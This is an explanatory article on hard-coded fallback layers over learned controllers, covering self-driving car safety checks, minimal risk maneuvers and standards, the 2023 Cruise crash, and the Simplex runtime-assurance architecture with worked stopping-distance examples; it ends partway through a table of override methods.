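# Designing hard-coded fallback behaviors layered over learned AI policies

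## What a fallback layer is and the terms it uses

A fallback layer is a part of an automated system that monitors a learned controller and replaces its output with a fixed response when preset conditions are met. Engineers build such layers into self-driving cars, aircraft, robots and, more recently, chatbots and software agents. In a self-driving car, for example, a neural network might propose a path for the next few seconds. A separate check compares that path with the expected movement of everyone nearby and predicts that the car will hit a pedestrian in a second and a half. The car then discards the path and runs a braking routine that an engineer wrote beforehand.

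The network in this example is the *learned policy*, a controller or model that learned to choose actions from data instead of following written rules. The *trigger* is the test that determines when the fallback takes over. The fixed response here is braking, but in other systems it may be pulling over, refusing a request or handing the request to a weaker model. The fallback layer consists of the trigger, the response and the logic that switches between the policy and the response. An *override* replaces or alters the policy's output.

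*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a very simple example. The system takes paths from two planners, one rule-based and one mostly learned, and tests each for a collision within two seconds that would be the car's fault. The test assumes that other road users keep their current velocity. The system discards any path that fails. If both fail, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s², about twice the rate of the emergency stops built into the two original planners. From 50 km/h, this stops the car in roughly 12 metres instead of 24.

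### Why engineers add one

Verifying a controller means showing that its output meets some requirement for every input in a stated range, including untested ones. This is hard for a learned planner because it computes its path from many numerical weights that no person wrote, and test drives cover only a few of the situations it will encounter. A two-second collision rule is easier to verify because it fits on a page, and an engineer can read it and work out what it will do with any given input.

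Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) argue in *SafetyNet* that a hand-written formula for balancing comfort, safety and progress on every kind of street is very hard to get right, whereas a small system that only detects and corrects bad paths takes far less engineering. They trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving and put a rule-based layer over it. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles. These counts include any approach within 5 cm of an obstacle, a road user or the edge of the road. More training data reduced collisions only slowly, but the layer kept them near zero even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving.

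The layer also made the car drive more timidly. It drove much slower than the recorded human driver and fell behind him 277 times per 1,000 miles, up from 213.9 without the layer.

The robotaxi company Waymo still treats a separate check on its planner as indispensable, even as models improve. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car on the road has no refresh button. Waymo has an interest in this argument because it competes with companies that rely on a single end-to-end network, but its cars have also driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

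### What "hard-coded" covers

"Hard-coded" describes a fallback's response, but often not its trigger. Vitelli and colleagues wrote their checks by hand, but the checks compare the planned path with the predicted positions of other road users, and the module that makes those predictions depends on the car's perception system. If the perception system misses a cyclist, the checks will run correctly but won't account for the cyclist.

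Waymo goes further and uses learning in the trigger itself. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an "AI-based" system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the same underlying model generates both the paths and some of the signals for validating them. It is unclear from Waymo's account how heavily the check relies on those signals. To the extent that it does, one mistake could corrupt both the path and the check.

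A trigger can make errors even when the fallback's response is perfectly predictable. A *false activation* occurs when the fallback takes over although the learned policy would have done no harm, and a *missed activation* occurs when the fallback should have taken over but didn't. Designers usually accept some false activations to avoid missed ones, so they set the trigger to catch a band of probably harmless cases, called the *safety margin*. For instance, Vitelli and colleagues reject paths that merely follow another car too closely.

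*Handback* is the return of authority to the learned policy. In *Mosaic*, it is automatic, because a planner's path takes precedence over the emergency stop as soon as the path passes the check. However, a delivery robot that has parked itself after a failure may need a person to drive it home.

Many people call these mechanisms "guardrails". *AI Guardrails* (2024), a University of York white paper by safety engineers, argues that the word may oversimplify and that the field would do better to borrow more specific risk controls from safety engineering. That seems right for fallback layers. Unlike a roadside barrier, a fallback layer has to detect a problem, take control from the learned policy, act, and then return control, and it can fail at each step.

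### Rules outside the model and rules trained into it

A designer who wants a car to stop at red lights can train the policy to do so or can block any path that crosses the stop line on red. Chatbot developers face the same choice between training a model to refuse and putting a separate classifier around it.

The San Francisco planner shows both methods at work on one quantity. Vitelli and colleagues trained it to minimize

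L = Σₜ ( ‖pₜ − p̂ₜ‖₁ + α‖kₜ‖₂ + β‖jₜ‖₂ ),

where pₜ is the planned position and heading at time t, p̂ₜ is the target taken from the human driver, kₜ is the curvature of the path and jₜ is the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The weights α and β set the price of sharp turns and jerky driving. This makes jerky paths rarer, but it sets no ceiling, because a large enough gain in the first term can pay for them. At the planner's output, a fixed formula then clips jerk and curvature to set limits. The clip holds for every input, familiar or not.

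Training shapes everything the policy does and can cover situations that no one thought to write down, but it gives the policy only a tendency to behave well. The planner had learned from competent human drivers, yet it still proposed running a red light, cut corners, and treated buses as if they were the size of cars. Some of its failures to yield were a side effect of training, because the team had artificially shifted the car's position in the training examples to make the planner more robust.

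An outside rule guarantees that no path that breaks it will reach the wheels, provided the inputs are right and the switch and brakes work. Control engineers have long relied on this kind of guarantee in the Simplex architecture, where a simple, verified controller backs up a complex one. The guarantee applies only to what the rule covers. The two-second check in *Mosaic* does not cover driving off the road or against traffic, which a separate scoring step handles. It cut at-fault collisions in the benchmark tests from 25 for either planner alone to 16. In one of the San Francisco team's simulated failures, no rule limited how close the car could drive to the lane boundary, and when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, even the fallback path left too little room.

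### The automotive vocabulary

Most of the exact terms come from the car industry. SAE International, an association of engineers, maintains the main glossary, J3016, titled *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It defines the *operational design domain* as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, such as certain roads, weather, speeds or hours of the day. When the vehicle leaves that domain, or a failure stops the system from driving reliably, a person or the system must respond, and SAE calls this response the *fallback*. At Level 3 of SAE's automation scale, the system drives but may call on a person to take over, while at Level 4 it must manage the fallback itself.

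The fallback may end in a *minimal risk condition*, a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle reaches it through a *minimal risk maneuver*. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in an EU-funded vocabulary, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault pulls onto the hard shoulder, stops gently and switches on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (laser range sensor) stops immediately. ISO (2024), the international standards body, has published control and test procedures for the two simplest maneuvers, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. The standard excludes methods for detecting when a maneuver is needed, so an engineer must specify the trigger separately.

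SAE's term "fallback" covers less than a fallback layer does. SAE counts emergency reactions to other road users as normal operation, so braking for the pedestrian in the opening example would not qualify as fallback.

In a 2022 essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith described a flaw in SAE's definition of the minimal risk condition. SAE allows the condition to vary with the type and extent of the system's failure. Read literally, this makes the condition whatever state the system can still reach. A car whose only fallback is to stop in its lane would then always achieve a minimal risk condition and count as Level 4, even though a car that stops but cannot reliably reach the shoulder has long been the standard example of Level 3.

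Smith would split the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best the system can achieve given its own faults and limits. The *expected* condition depends only on the road and the rest of the vehicle. If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may satisfy both, because no driver could do better. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors and the system can no longer detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane is attainable but falls short of what is expected, and the driving system has failed. He concedes that the split requires a line between the driving system and the vehicle, which is awkward to draw because some parts, such as a brake actuator, could belong to either. Still, unlike the official definition, his version gives reviewers a standard for judging a design.

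UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The drafters prefer the term "mitigated risk condition". Their guidance, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, still does not specify where a car should stop. It might stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in a parking spot. SAE's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), which commented on the draft in April, noted that manufacturers would not have to report a vehicle that reached the condition in an unsafe place, and that the text did not define an unsafe place.

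### Broken parts and parts that are not good enough

Two standards cover different ways a car's electronics can cause harm. ISO 26262 covers *functional safety*, which concerns hazards that arise when something departs from its specified behavior, such as when a wire breaks or a memory chip corrupts a value. ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", meaning an inadequate specification or parts that do not perform well enough.

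Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, describe an object detector that misses an obstacle because of bad weather or the obstacle's unusual appearance, even though nothing has broken. Missing it in one camera frame may not matter, since the car can brake harder a moment later, but repeated misses as the car approaches can cause a crash. SOTIF engineers call the circumstances that bring out such a weakness a "triggering condition". The term is easy to confuse with a fallback layer's trigger, which is a test that somebody builds.

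Learned policies fall mostly under SOTIF because their typical errors are of this kind. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, so a network that overlooks one has not violated its specification in any useful sense. It has a measured error rate, and the missed pedestrian is one of those errors. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that ISO 26262 does not yet adequately address such weaknesses in AI components, while ISO 21448 explicitly includes them. A faulty chip that scrambles the network's weights still falls under functional safety.

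A broken sensor can often report its own fault, but a learned policy that is wrong with high confidence raises no alarm. It also may not meet either of SAE's conditions for fallback, which are a malfunction or an exit from the system's design domain. For example, a planner could meet neither condition and still propose running a red light, on a clear day and on a street it was designed for. To catch that error, the fallback layer's trigger has to evaluate the proposed action itself.

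Anyone who builds or assesses a fallback layer needs to know how the override and the policy affect each other. On San Francisco's streets, the fallback had control for about 7.9% of the driving time, and each time the planner had to resume from a position it had not planned. They also need to know how the trigger fails, since it may depend on the same perception as the policy. Finally, they need to know whether the harm the layer prevents justifies the harm it adds. Vitelli and colleagues accepted about 63 more episodes of slow driving per 1,000 miles in return for about 87 fewer collisions, and considered this necessary. But the simulated traffic adjusted its speed to avoid crashes, so the experiment could not measure how often a real driver would hit the slower car from behind.

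## Choosing the state to fall back to

Before writing a fallback response, engineers have to decide what state the system should end up in. For a car, this mostly means deciding where to stop and how to get there. Engineers list the failures that could require a fallback and work out what the car can still sense and control after each one. Then they rank the end states it can still reach by risk.

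ISO's standard on minimal risk maneuvers, *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024), gives a starting list of events: a part of the driving system or vehicle fails, the car is about to leave its operational design domain, or, at Level 3, the person in the driver's seat does not respond to a request to take over.

These events leave the car with very different abilities. A robotaxi that detects fog ahead still has all its sensors, steering and brakes, and it may have several minutes to find a parking space. If its front cameras fail on a highway bend, it has a few seconds and can no longer see the lane markings. A Level 3 car with a sleeping driver may have no faults. The ranking covers only what Bryant Walker Smith calls attainable conditions. A designer who also writes down the best place the road offers, which Smith calls the expected condition, can see how far each fallback falls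 short of it.

### Why a stopped car is not always safe

A stopped car endangers almost nobody in a parking lot, but in the fast lane of a highway other drivers may not be able to avoid it. A driver at 30 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 21 metres. At 120 km/h she needs about 190 metres, or about 120 with emergency braking at 8 m/s². If the stopped car is just past a bend, she may not see it in time.

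Braking to a halt is a reasonable only fallback for a slow shuttle but a poor one for a car on a highway. Stopping can also be a poor fallback for a software agent, because halting halfway through a task can leave the system in an inconsistent state.

*Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles* (García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, 2026) uses a ranking of stopping places that draws on work by the British standards body BSI. Designated parking areas carry the lowest risk, followed by lay-bys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, and bus or cycle lanes. A stop that completely blocks a traffic lane carries the highest risk. This default order can change with the shape of the site, the weather, traffic density, the number of passengers, or the type of cargo. For example, a hard shoulder may be too narrow for a car, or a barrier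 may leave no room on it.

García and colleagues also want roads to offer better places to stop. They propose "safe harbors", which would be small parking lots on spare land at interchanges, and "emergency refuge lanes", which would run beside the hard shoulder and hold several cars. To size the lanes, the team had three owners pull in behind a parked car at 10, 20 and 30 km/h, ten times at each speed. Human drivers did all the parking, so the trial gives little evidence on whether a car with failing sensors could get into a lane of that size.

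A safe harbor may also be several kilometres away, and a car in trouble has to drive there. A simple way to write the trade-off for a fallback option a is

R(a) = M(a) + s(a) · T,

where M(a) is the risk of the maneuver, s(a) is the risk per minute of standing in the final position, and T is the number of minutes until someone moves the car. Reaching the shoulder usually involves a larger M than stopping in the lane and a smaller s. The shoulder is then the better choice when

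T > (M_shoulder − M_lane) / (s_lane − s_shoulder).

With healthy sensors, the numerator of this fraction is small, so the shoulder is better even for a short wait. If the car has lost the radar that covers the next lane, changing lanes is much riskier, and stopping where it is may be better, especially on a quiet road with help nearby. T can be very long when a whole fleet stops at once and recovery crews cannot reach every car.

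### The three standard maneuvers

ISO 23793-1 classifies maneuvers by where the car ends up and how much steering it needs to get there. In a *straight stop* (type 1), the car only brakes. In an *in-lane stop* (type 2), it brakes and steers to stay in its lane. In a *road-shoulder stop* (type 3), it moves out of traffic.

*Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026), a study from Keio University, lists the information a car needs for such maneuvers on a highway. The table below combines its list with the ISO types.

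| Maneuver | What the car must control | What it must detect | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes | Vehicles and obstacles ahead and behind | Straight ahead, usually in the lane |
| In-lane stop | Brakes and steering | The same, plus lane markings | In the lane |
| Road-shoulder stop | Brakes and steering, through at least one lane change | The same, plus traffic in neighboring lanes, the edges of the shoulder and any barriers | Outside the traffic |

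The straight stop needs the least equipment, but the more the road curves, the further it takes the car out of its lane. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 120 km/h travels about 139 metres before it stops. If it holds a straight line on a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, it ends up nearly 10 metres to the side of its lane, which is more than two lane widths. At city speeds the error is much smaller because the car stops in a much shorter distance.

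The Keio engineers used a hazard and operability study, a method in which analysts apply guide words such as "no" and "part of" to everything a system needs and ask what could go wrong. Their model car had one lidar, eight radars and four cameras. They assumed a failed sensor sends no data at all and traced which information the car would lose.

If the car loses its front cameras, it can't see the lane markings. This puts both lane keeping and lane changing at risk, so the straight stop is the natural choice. Losing the sensors that cover one neighboring lane affects only lane changes in that direction, so the car can still stop in its lane. The most serious case is losing the measured distance to vehicles in the car's own lane, because every maneuver involves braking.

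The Keio strategy places virtual objects in areas the car can no longer sense, as if another vehicle might be there. The software then calculates the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) and the time headway (the gap divided by the car's own speed). Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, 60 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s. The time to collision is 6 seconds and the headway is 2 seconds. If the car has to assume a stationary object at the same distance, the time to collision falls to 2 seconds, and the car must slow down much sooner.

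The strategy lowered the risk of collision in three simulated highway scenarios, but it relies on the car detecting which sensor has failed. If a faulty sensor keeps sending wrong data, there is no blind area to fill with a virtual object.

The Keio study describes the ISO selection order as conservative. A car should prefer the shoulder to its own lane where both are possible, and it should generally avoid switching to a more complex maneuver partway through.

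ISO also separates minimal risk maneuvers from emergency braking. The maneuver should stop the car in the "safest achievable way", which often means stopping more gradually than the car could. It may break traffic rules if this lowers the risk, for instance by stopping in a live lane. Collision avoidance keeps running during the maneuver, so a car pulling over to the shoulder can still brake hard for a pedestrian.

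Once the maneuver has begun, the driving system cannot return to normal by itself. This is stricter than the automatic handback in *Mosaic*. The difference makes sense because a planner that proposes one bad path may propose a good one a moment later, while a broken lidar will still be broken.

If the driving system is too badly damaged to perform any of the three maneuvers, the last resort is what ISO calls a "failure mitigation strategy". This is a function of the vehicle, not the driving system, and it brings the car to a controlled stop in its path.

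ISO left triggers out of the standard because there are many possible causes and the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. A car could therefore pass every test in the standard and still stop in response to the wrong event.

### Hierarchies and the "minimal risk event"

The best end state a system can reach depends on the failure, so a design needs several end states, ranked by preference. Gyllenhammar and colleagues (2021) argue for such hierarchies in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*. They start from the *safety case*, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers can keep this argument manageable by limiting it to the operational design domain, but the car then needs a way to avoid leaving that domain, such as stopping in a minimal risk condition. Because systems can degrade in many ways, no single condition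 will always be reachable. According to the Keio study's summary, the levels of the hierarchy depend on the car's surroundings and how much time it has.

For a robotaxi on a highway, the top level of such a hierarchy might be to take the next exit and park, which requires nearly full driving ability for several minutes. The levels below that might be to stop on the shoulder, then to stop in the lane, then to brake in a straight line. Each level has preconditions, and the fallback layer picks the highest level whose preconditions hold. The lowest level must require almost nothing, since the car will use it when everything above it has failed. The weak point is that the car has to check these preconditions itself, using equipment that may be faulty.

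BSI went further in 2024 with the *minimal risk event*, which assesses the end state, the maneuver and the trigger together. García and colleagues describe the aim as the lowest overall risk across all three. A designer who ranks only the end states might send a car with impaired sensors across two lanes of traffic to reach a good stopping place. The trigger matters too because it affects the risk of the maneuver. For example, pulling over because rain is getting heavier carries different risks from pulling over after a collision.

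García's team also recommends that the car keep reassessing its position after it stops. A car that parks because of severe weather may need to move somewhere safer if the weather gets worse. This is good advice as long as the car's model of its surroundings is still accurate enough for driving.

### What regulators require

UN Regulation 157 applies to automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car in its lane while a person remains available to take over. If the person does not respond to a takeover request, the car has to stop itself. The Keio study reports that the regulation provides for a controlled stop in the current lane, with braking of around 4 m/s² or more when safety requires it. Braking at 4 m/s² is half as hard as the emergency stop in *Mosaic* and takes just over eight seconds to stop a car from 120 km/h, which gives drivers behind more time to notice. The study also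 cites a 2022 EU regulation under which a maneuver after a brake or steering failure should take account of the vehicle's remaining performance.

The newer UN rules also cover cars with no standby driver. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an explainer from the vehicle-software company Autocrypt, describes how the rules classify automated driving features by whether they need a "fallback user". If a feature needs one and nobody is available or responds, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, the new rules' name for a minimal risk condition.

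The draft guidance summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves the stopping place open. It calls for the car to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and allows hazard lights. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a drafting proposal to remove the square brackets, which mark unsettled text, from around a deceleration threshold in one of the annexes. That threshold is also 4 m/s².

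It is less clear whether the stopping place must be legal. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a comment on the April draft, proposes that a car leaving its operational design domain must aim for a safe place that complies with traffic rules, whether or not it has a fallback user. But ISO lets a car break traffic rules during a minimal risk maneuver. The two positions are compatible if the cause of the stop decides which applies. A car can often detect that it is nearing the end of its design domain and plan a lawful stop, but after a sudden failure it may only be able to stop in its own lane.

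The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, objects more broadly to the draft's requirement that automated cars comply with traffic rules. It points out that state and local traffic laws vary and often require judgment, which makes them hard to turn into an objective federal standard.

As of early December 2026, the UN forum's approval does not yet by itself require manufacturers to meet these rules. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, one of the two texts covered by the June vote, takes effect only through national law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each signatory should start its own process to adopt all or part of such a regulation, and must give its reasons in writing if it cannot.

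The parallel text, UN Regulation No. 185, lets countries recognize each other's vehicle approvals but is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will enter into force in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. It may soon change, since GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group already expects at least two rounds of amendments.

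### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The driverless car hit her too, then stopped. According to Fortune (2024), it then began to pull over while she was pinned between its wheels, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

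Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to establish what Cruise had told officials about the crash, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analyzed the technical cause. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with California's utilities regulator. Quinn Emanuel explicitly left the safety of the cars to engineers, so the technical explanation comes from Exponent.

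Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent identified. The system failed to detect the woman's location, and it was wrong about which part of the car had hit her and about the car's own position. As a result, the car continued when it should have made an emergency stop. According to Cruise, the system treated a frontal collision as a side impact.

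All three errors are in the diagnosis, not in the brakes or steering. After a minor side impact, pulling over is sensible because it clears the lane, and the edge of the road ranks above a live lane on almost any list of stopping places. But after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the person may be under the car, and any movement could injure them further.

Some invented numbers show how a policy of pulling over can be right on average and terrible in a case like this. Suppose that staying in the lane after a collision adds 5 units of harm on average, because of the traffic behind. Pulling over adds 1 unit if nobody is under the car and 1,000 units if somebody is. If p is the probability that somebody is under the car, pulling over is better only when

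(1 − p) · 1 + p · 1,000 < 5,

or when p is below about 0.4%. If one collision in 1,000 leaves a person under the car, pulling over after every collision causes about 2 units of harm on average, and an engineer who compares averages will choose it over staying put. But once a car has hit a pedestrian and lost track of her, p is far above 0.4%, and the average over all collisions is no longer relevant.

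So an engineer who ranks end states also needs to consider how bad each maneuver would be if the diagnosis behind it were wrong. Staying still keeps other options open. A stationary car can still pull over after somebody has looked underneath it, but nobody can undo the dragging. The Cruise car had already stopped when it began the more complex maneuver, and the system needed better evidence to justify moving again than it had needed to stop.

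The Keio method would not have flagged this case, since it deals with sensors that have stopped working entirely. García's advice to keep reassessing after a stop could make such a case worse if the reassessment relies on the same mistaken reading of the scene. A car could instead stay where it is after any sign of contact with a person, even when it estimates that the contact was minor. This would block some lanes unnecessarily, but on a city street that usually does little harm.

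The crash also shows why a report on a fallback should cover the maneuver as well as the final stop. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of failing to disclose the pull-over. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's staff had relied on a video to show the pull-over without pointing it out, and that a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly in three meetings. In its April comments on the new UN rules, SAE noted that the text does not require a report when a car gets into conflicts before reaching a mitigated risk condition. Other provisions would probably require a report of a serious injury, but a near miss during a pull-over might go unreported.

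The draft UN rules, as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, require a car to remain stationary after a crash "unless directed by a road safety agent". The car's response then no longer depends on whether its software has correctly identified the type of collision. The Alliance objects that emergency crews may take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. This is a serious concern on a fast road, where each extra minute in the lane adds risk. A later proposal on driverless features, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, would clarify that an exception applies when the vehicle needs to be moved before anyone can verify the state of its driving system. An appropriate user could then take control, or the road safety agent could drive the car manually.

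## Building the override: what it changes and when it acts

Once designers have chosen a fallback state, they need to make sure the system can still reach it when the fallback takes over. A car that starts braking five metres from a wall at 50 km/h is responding correctly, but it will still hit the wall. The override has to act while the fallback can still succeed, which is often well before anything looks wrong. Designers also have to decide how much of the learned policy's output to change. They can discard all of it for a while or correct a single action.

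### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A decision module chooses between an advanced controller, here the learned policy, and a simple one. The advanced controller does the job better but offers no guarantees, whereas engineers can prove what the simple one will do. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software on running systems.

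The decision module works in short cycles, often many times a second. In each cycle, the policy proposes an action, and the module predicts the state that the action would lead to. If the simple controller could still keep the system safe starting from that state, the action goes through. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over immediately, while the system is still in a state it can handle.

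To write this down, let x be the current state (for a car, its position and speed), u_L the action that the learned policy proposes, and w a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The function f gives the next state. Let R be the *recoverable set*, which contains every state from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. The module lets u_L through only if

f(x, u_L, w) ∈ R for every disturbance w in the assumed range.

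The safety proof is a short induction. Suppose the system starts in R. If the proposed action passes the check, the next state is in R by definition. If the action fails the check, the fallback acts, and because the fallback can handle every state in R, it moves the system to another state it can handle. Either way the system stays in R. The proof does not depend on how the policy chooses actions, so engineers can retrain or replace the policy without redoing the proof.

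R is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. The car five metres from the wall has not hit anything, but it is already outside R. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that this is why a decision module cannot just check whether the next state is safe. Physical systems have inertia, so by the time a state is visibly unsafe, it may be too late to correct it.

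### A stopping-distance example

Consider a car moving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle. Its fallback brakes at 6 m/s², after a delay of 0.2 seconds. The distance it needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2b) = 15 × 0.2 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 3 + 18.75 = 21.75 m.

A trigger that fires when the obstacle is 21.75 metres away can fire too late. If the decision module runs every 0.1 seconds and lets the policy continue for one more cycle, the car travels another 1.5 metres before the module can intervene. The module must therefore start braking whenever the gap is less than 23.25 metres. This rule applies the recoverability condition to the next state. It assumes that the car holds its speed during the cycle. If the policy accelerates, the car needs slightly more room.

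On a wet road the same car may only manage 3 m/s². Braking then takes 37.5 metres, and the delay and the extra cycle bring the total to 42 metres. If the module still assumes 6 m/s², it lets the car get within 23.25 metres before braking, and the car hits the obstacle at about 10.6 m/s (38 km/h). The software worked as specified and the induction is still valid, but the induction assumed more friction than the wet road provides.

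A designer could assume a deceleration of 3 m/s² at all times. On a dry road, the fallback would then brake for obstacles up to 18.75 metres further away than necessary, causing many false activations. The car could instead estimate friction from the weather and the slip of its tyres, but then the guarantee would depend on an uncertain detector. The designer could also limit the car's speed in the rain. At just under 11 m/s, the car can stop within 23.25 metres even on the wet road.

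### Finding the recoverable set

A single formula gives R for a car that brakes in a straight line, but R is harder to calculate for most systems. Mehmood and colleagues note that engineers can calculate a fallback and its switching rule directly when the equations of motion and the safety limits are linear, but have no direct method when they are nonlinear. Engineers usually estimate R in those cases.

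Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) did this for a parcel-delivery robot in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path on a two-metre-wide sidewalk. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning on recorded runs of three conventional controllers. The fallback was *pure pursuit*, a simple rule that steers toward a point one metre ahead on the path, with speed capped at 0.5 m/s.

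To find which states the fallback could recover from, the team started it from 11,907 combinations of position and heading on each of 100 random paths, about 1.19 million simulations in all. From the starting states they judged recoverable, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from its path. The robot can move at most 5 cm in one control cycle, so they set the distance limit 5 cm lower, at 0.631 metres. The trigger also fires if the robot's heading is too far off.

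They then tested the design with a policy whose training they had deliberately cut short. On a track with square corners, the robot strayed by up to 2.75 metres under this policy alone and by up to 0.936 metres with the fallback. The second figure exceeded the 0.681 metres that the simulations had predicted, because the sharp corners produced situations that the random paths had not covered. The robot stayed within its 1-metre limit only because the limit left room for this error.

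The fallback also reduced speed. The fully trained policy averaged 0.730 m/s on the square track by itself and 0.492 m/s under Simplex. Pure pursuit alone averaged 0.490 m/s and stayed closer to the path, so on this track the learned policy added almost nothing. On a gently curved track, where the fallback hardly had to intervene, the combined system was about 9% faster than pure pursuit. An off-the-shelf conventional controller was faster than either, averaging 0.949 m/s on the square track and never straying more than 0.734 metres from the path. A Simplex design is therefore worth comparing with the best conventional controller available, as well as with the unprotected policy.

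Nesti and colleagues used a formula for the recoverable set of a different system, a pendulum that a motor balances upright. They approximated the set as an ellipsoid, the states for which

xᵀPx < 1,

where x holds the angles and speeds of the pendulum and its arm, and P is a matrix that makes the ellipsoid as large as possible without including unrecoverable states. The left-hand side serves as an instability index. Near 0 the pendulum is upright and steady, and near 1 the fallback may soon be unable to save it.

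The team acknowledges that a guarantee requires predicting the next state, but their monitor checks only the current one because it had too little time to do more. They argue that the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set, and they never saw the pendulum leave both in one step. This shortcut is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but in the car example it would mean leaving out the extra 1.5 metres.

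Their design also handles a policy that responds too late. The neural network runs under Linux, which does not guarantee response times, while the monitor and the fallback run under a small real-time operating system. Both systems share one chip, but a supervisory program isolates them, so a crash or cyberattack on the Linux side should not disable the fallback. If the network's output is out of date, the monitor switches to the fallback. This precaution was worthwhile because the slowest of 10,000 measured round trips took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available.

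### Checking the backup plan at run time

Classic Simplex requires engineers to prove in advance that the simple controller is safe. Black-Box Simplex, the variant that Mehmood and colleagues propose, replaces this proof with a check in every cycle. Neither controller needs to be trustworthy, and the backup can itself be a neural network. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The learned policy proposes its next command.
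2. The backup controller extends this command into a full sequence that should end somewhere safe, such as "hold speed for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a stop and stay there".
3. The decision module simulates the sequence. If the system stays safe throughout, and would stay safe if it repeated the last command forever, the module stores the sequence and carries out its first command.
4. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command from the sequence it had already stored.

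The system therefore always has a checked plan in reserve. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers produce, as long as the first stored sequence is safe and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. If disturbances are possible, the module has to calculate every state the system might reach instead of running a single simulation.

A module that rejected every new sequence would also satisfy this theorem, but it would never let the policy act. So the team also proves *transparency*, a theorem that the policy keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the backup controller finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence. Real backup controllers and modules will miss or reject some safe sequences, and the system will then override commands that were recoverable.

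In one demonstration, 15 simulated F-16 aircraft had to cross a circle at the same time. When neural networks flew them without the run-time check, there was a collision. With it, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) apart and settled into a pattern like a roundabout. Because a jet can't stop in the air, a safe sequence for such a group might end with each aircraft flying in a separate circle.

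The main drawbacks are computing time and the need for an accurate model of the system. The designer still has to define "safe" carefully, or a car that stops in the fast lane of a highway will count as permanently safe.

### Four ways to override

Simplex replaces the whole controller, but an override can change less. The table lists four options, from the largest change to the smallest.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs to know | Main cost |
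|---|---|---|---|
| Switching controllers | All of the policy's output until handback | The states from which the fallback can recover | The system loses the policy's skill for a while |
| Replacing one action | A single action or planned path | How to test an action, and which alternatives are available | The policy must continue from a position it did not plan |
| Shield | The list of actions open to the policy | The consequences of each possible action | The calculation grows quickly with the number of states and actions |
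| Control barrier function | The action, by the smallest safe amount | The equations of motion and a formula for the safety margin | A suitable formula can be hard to find |

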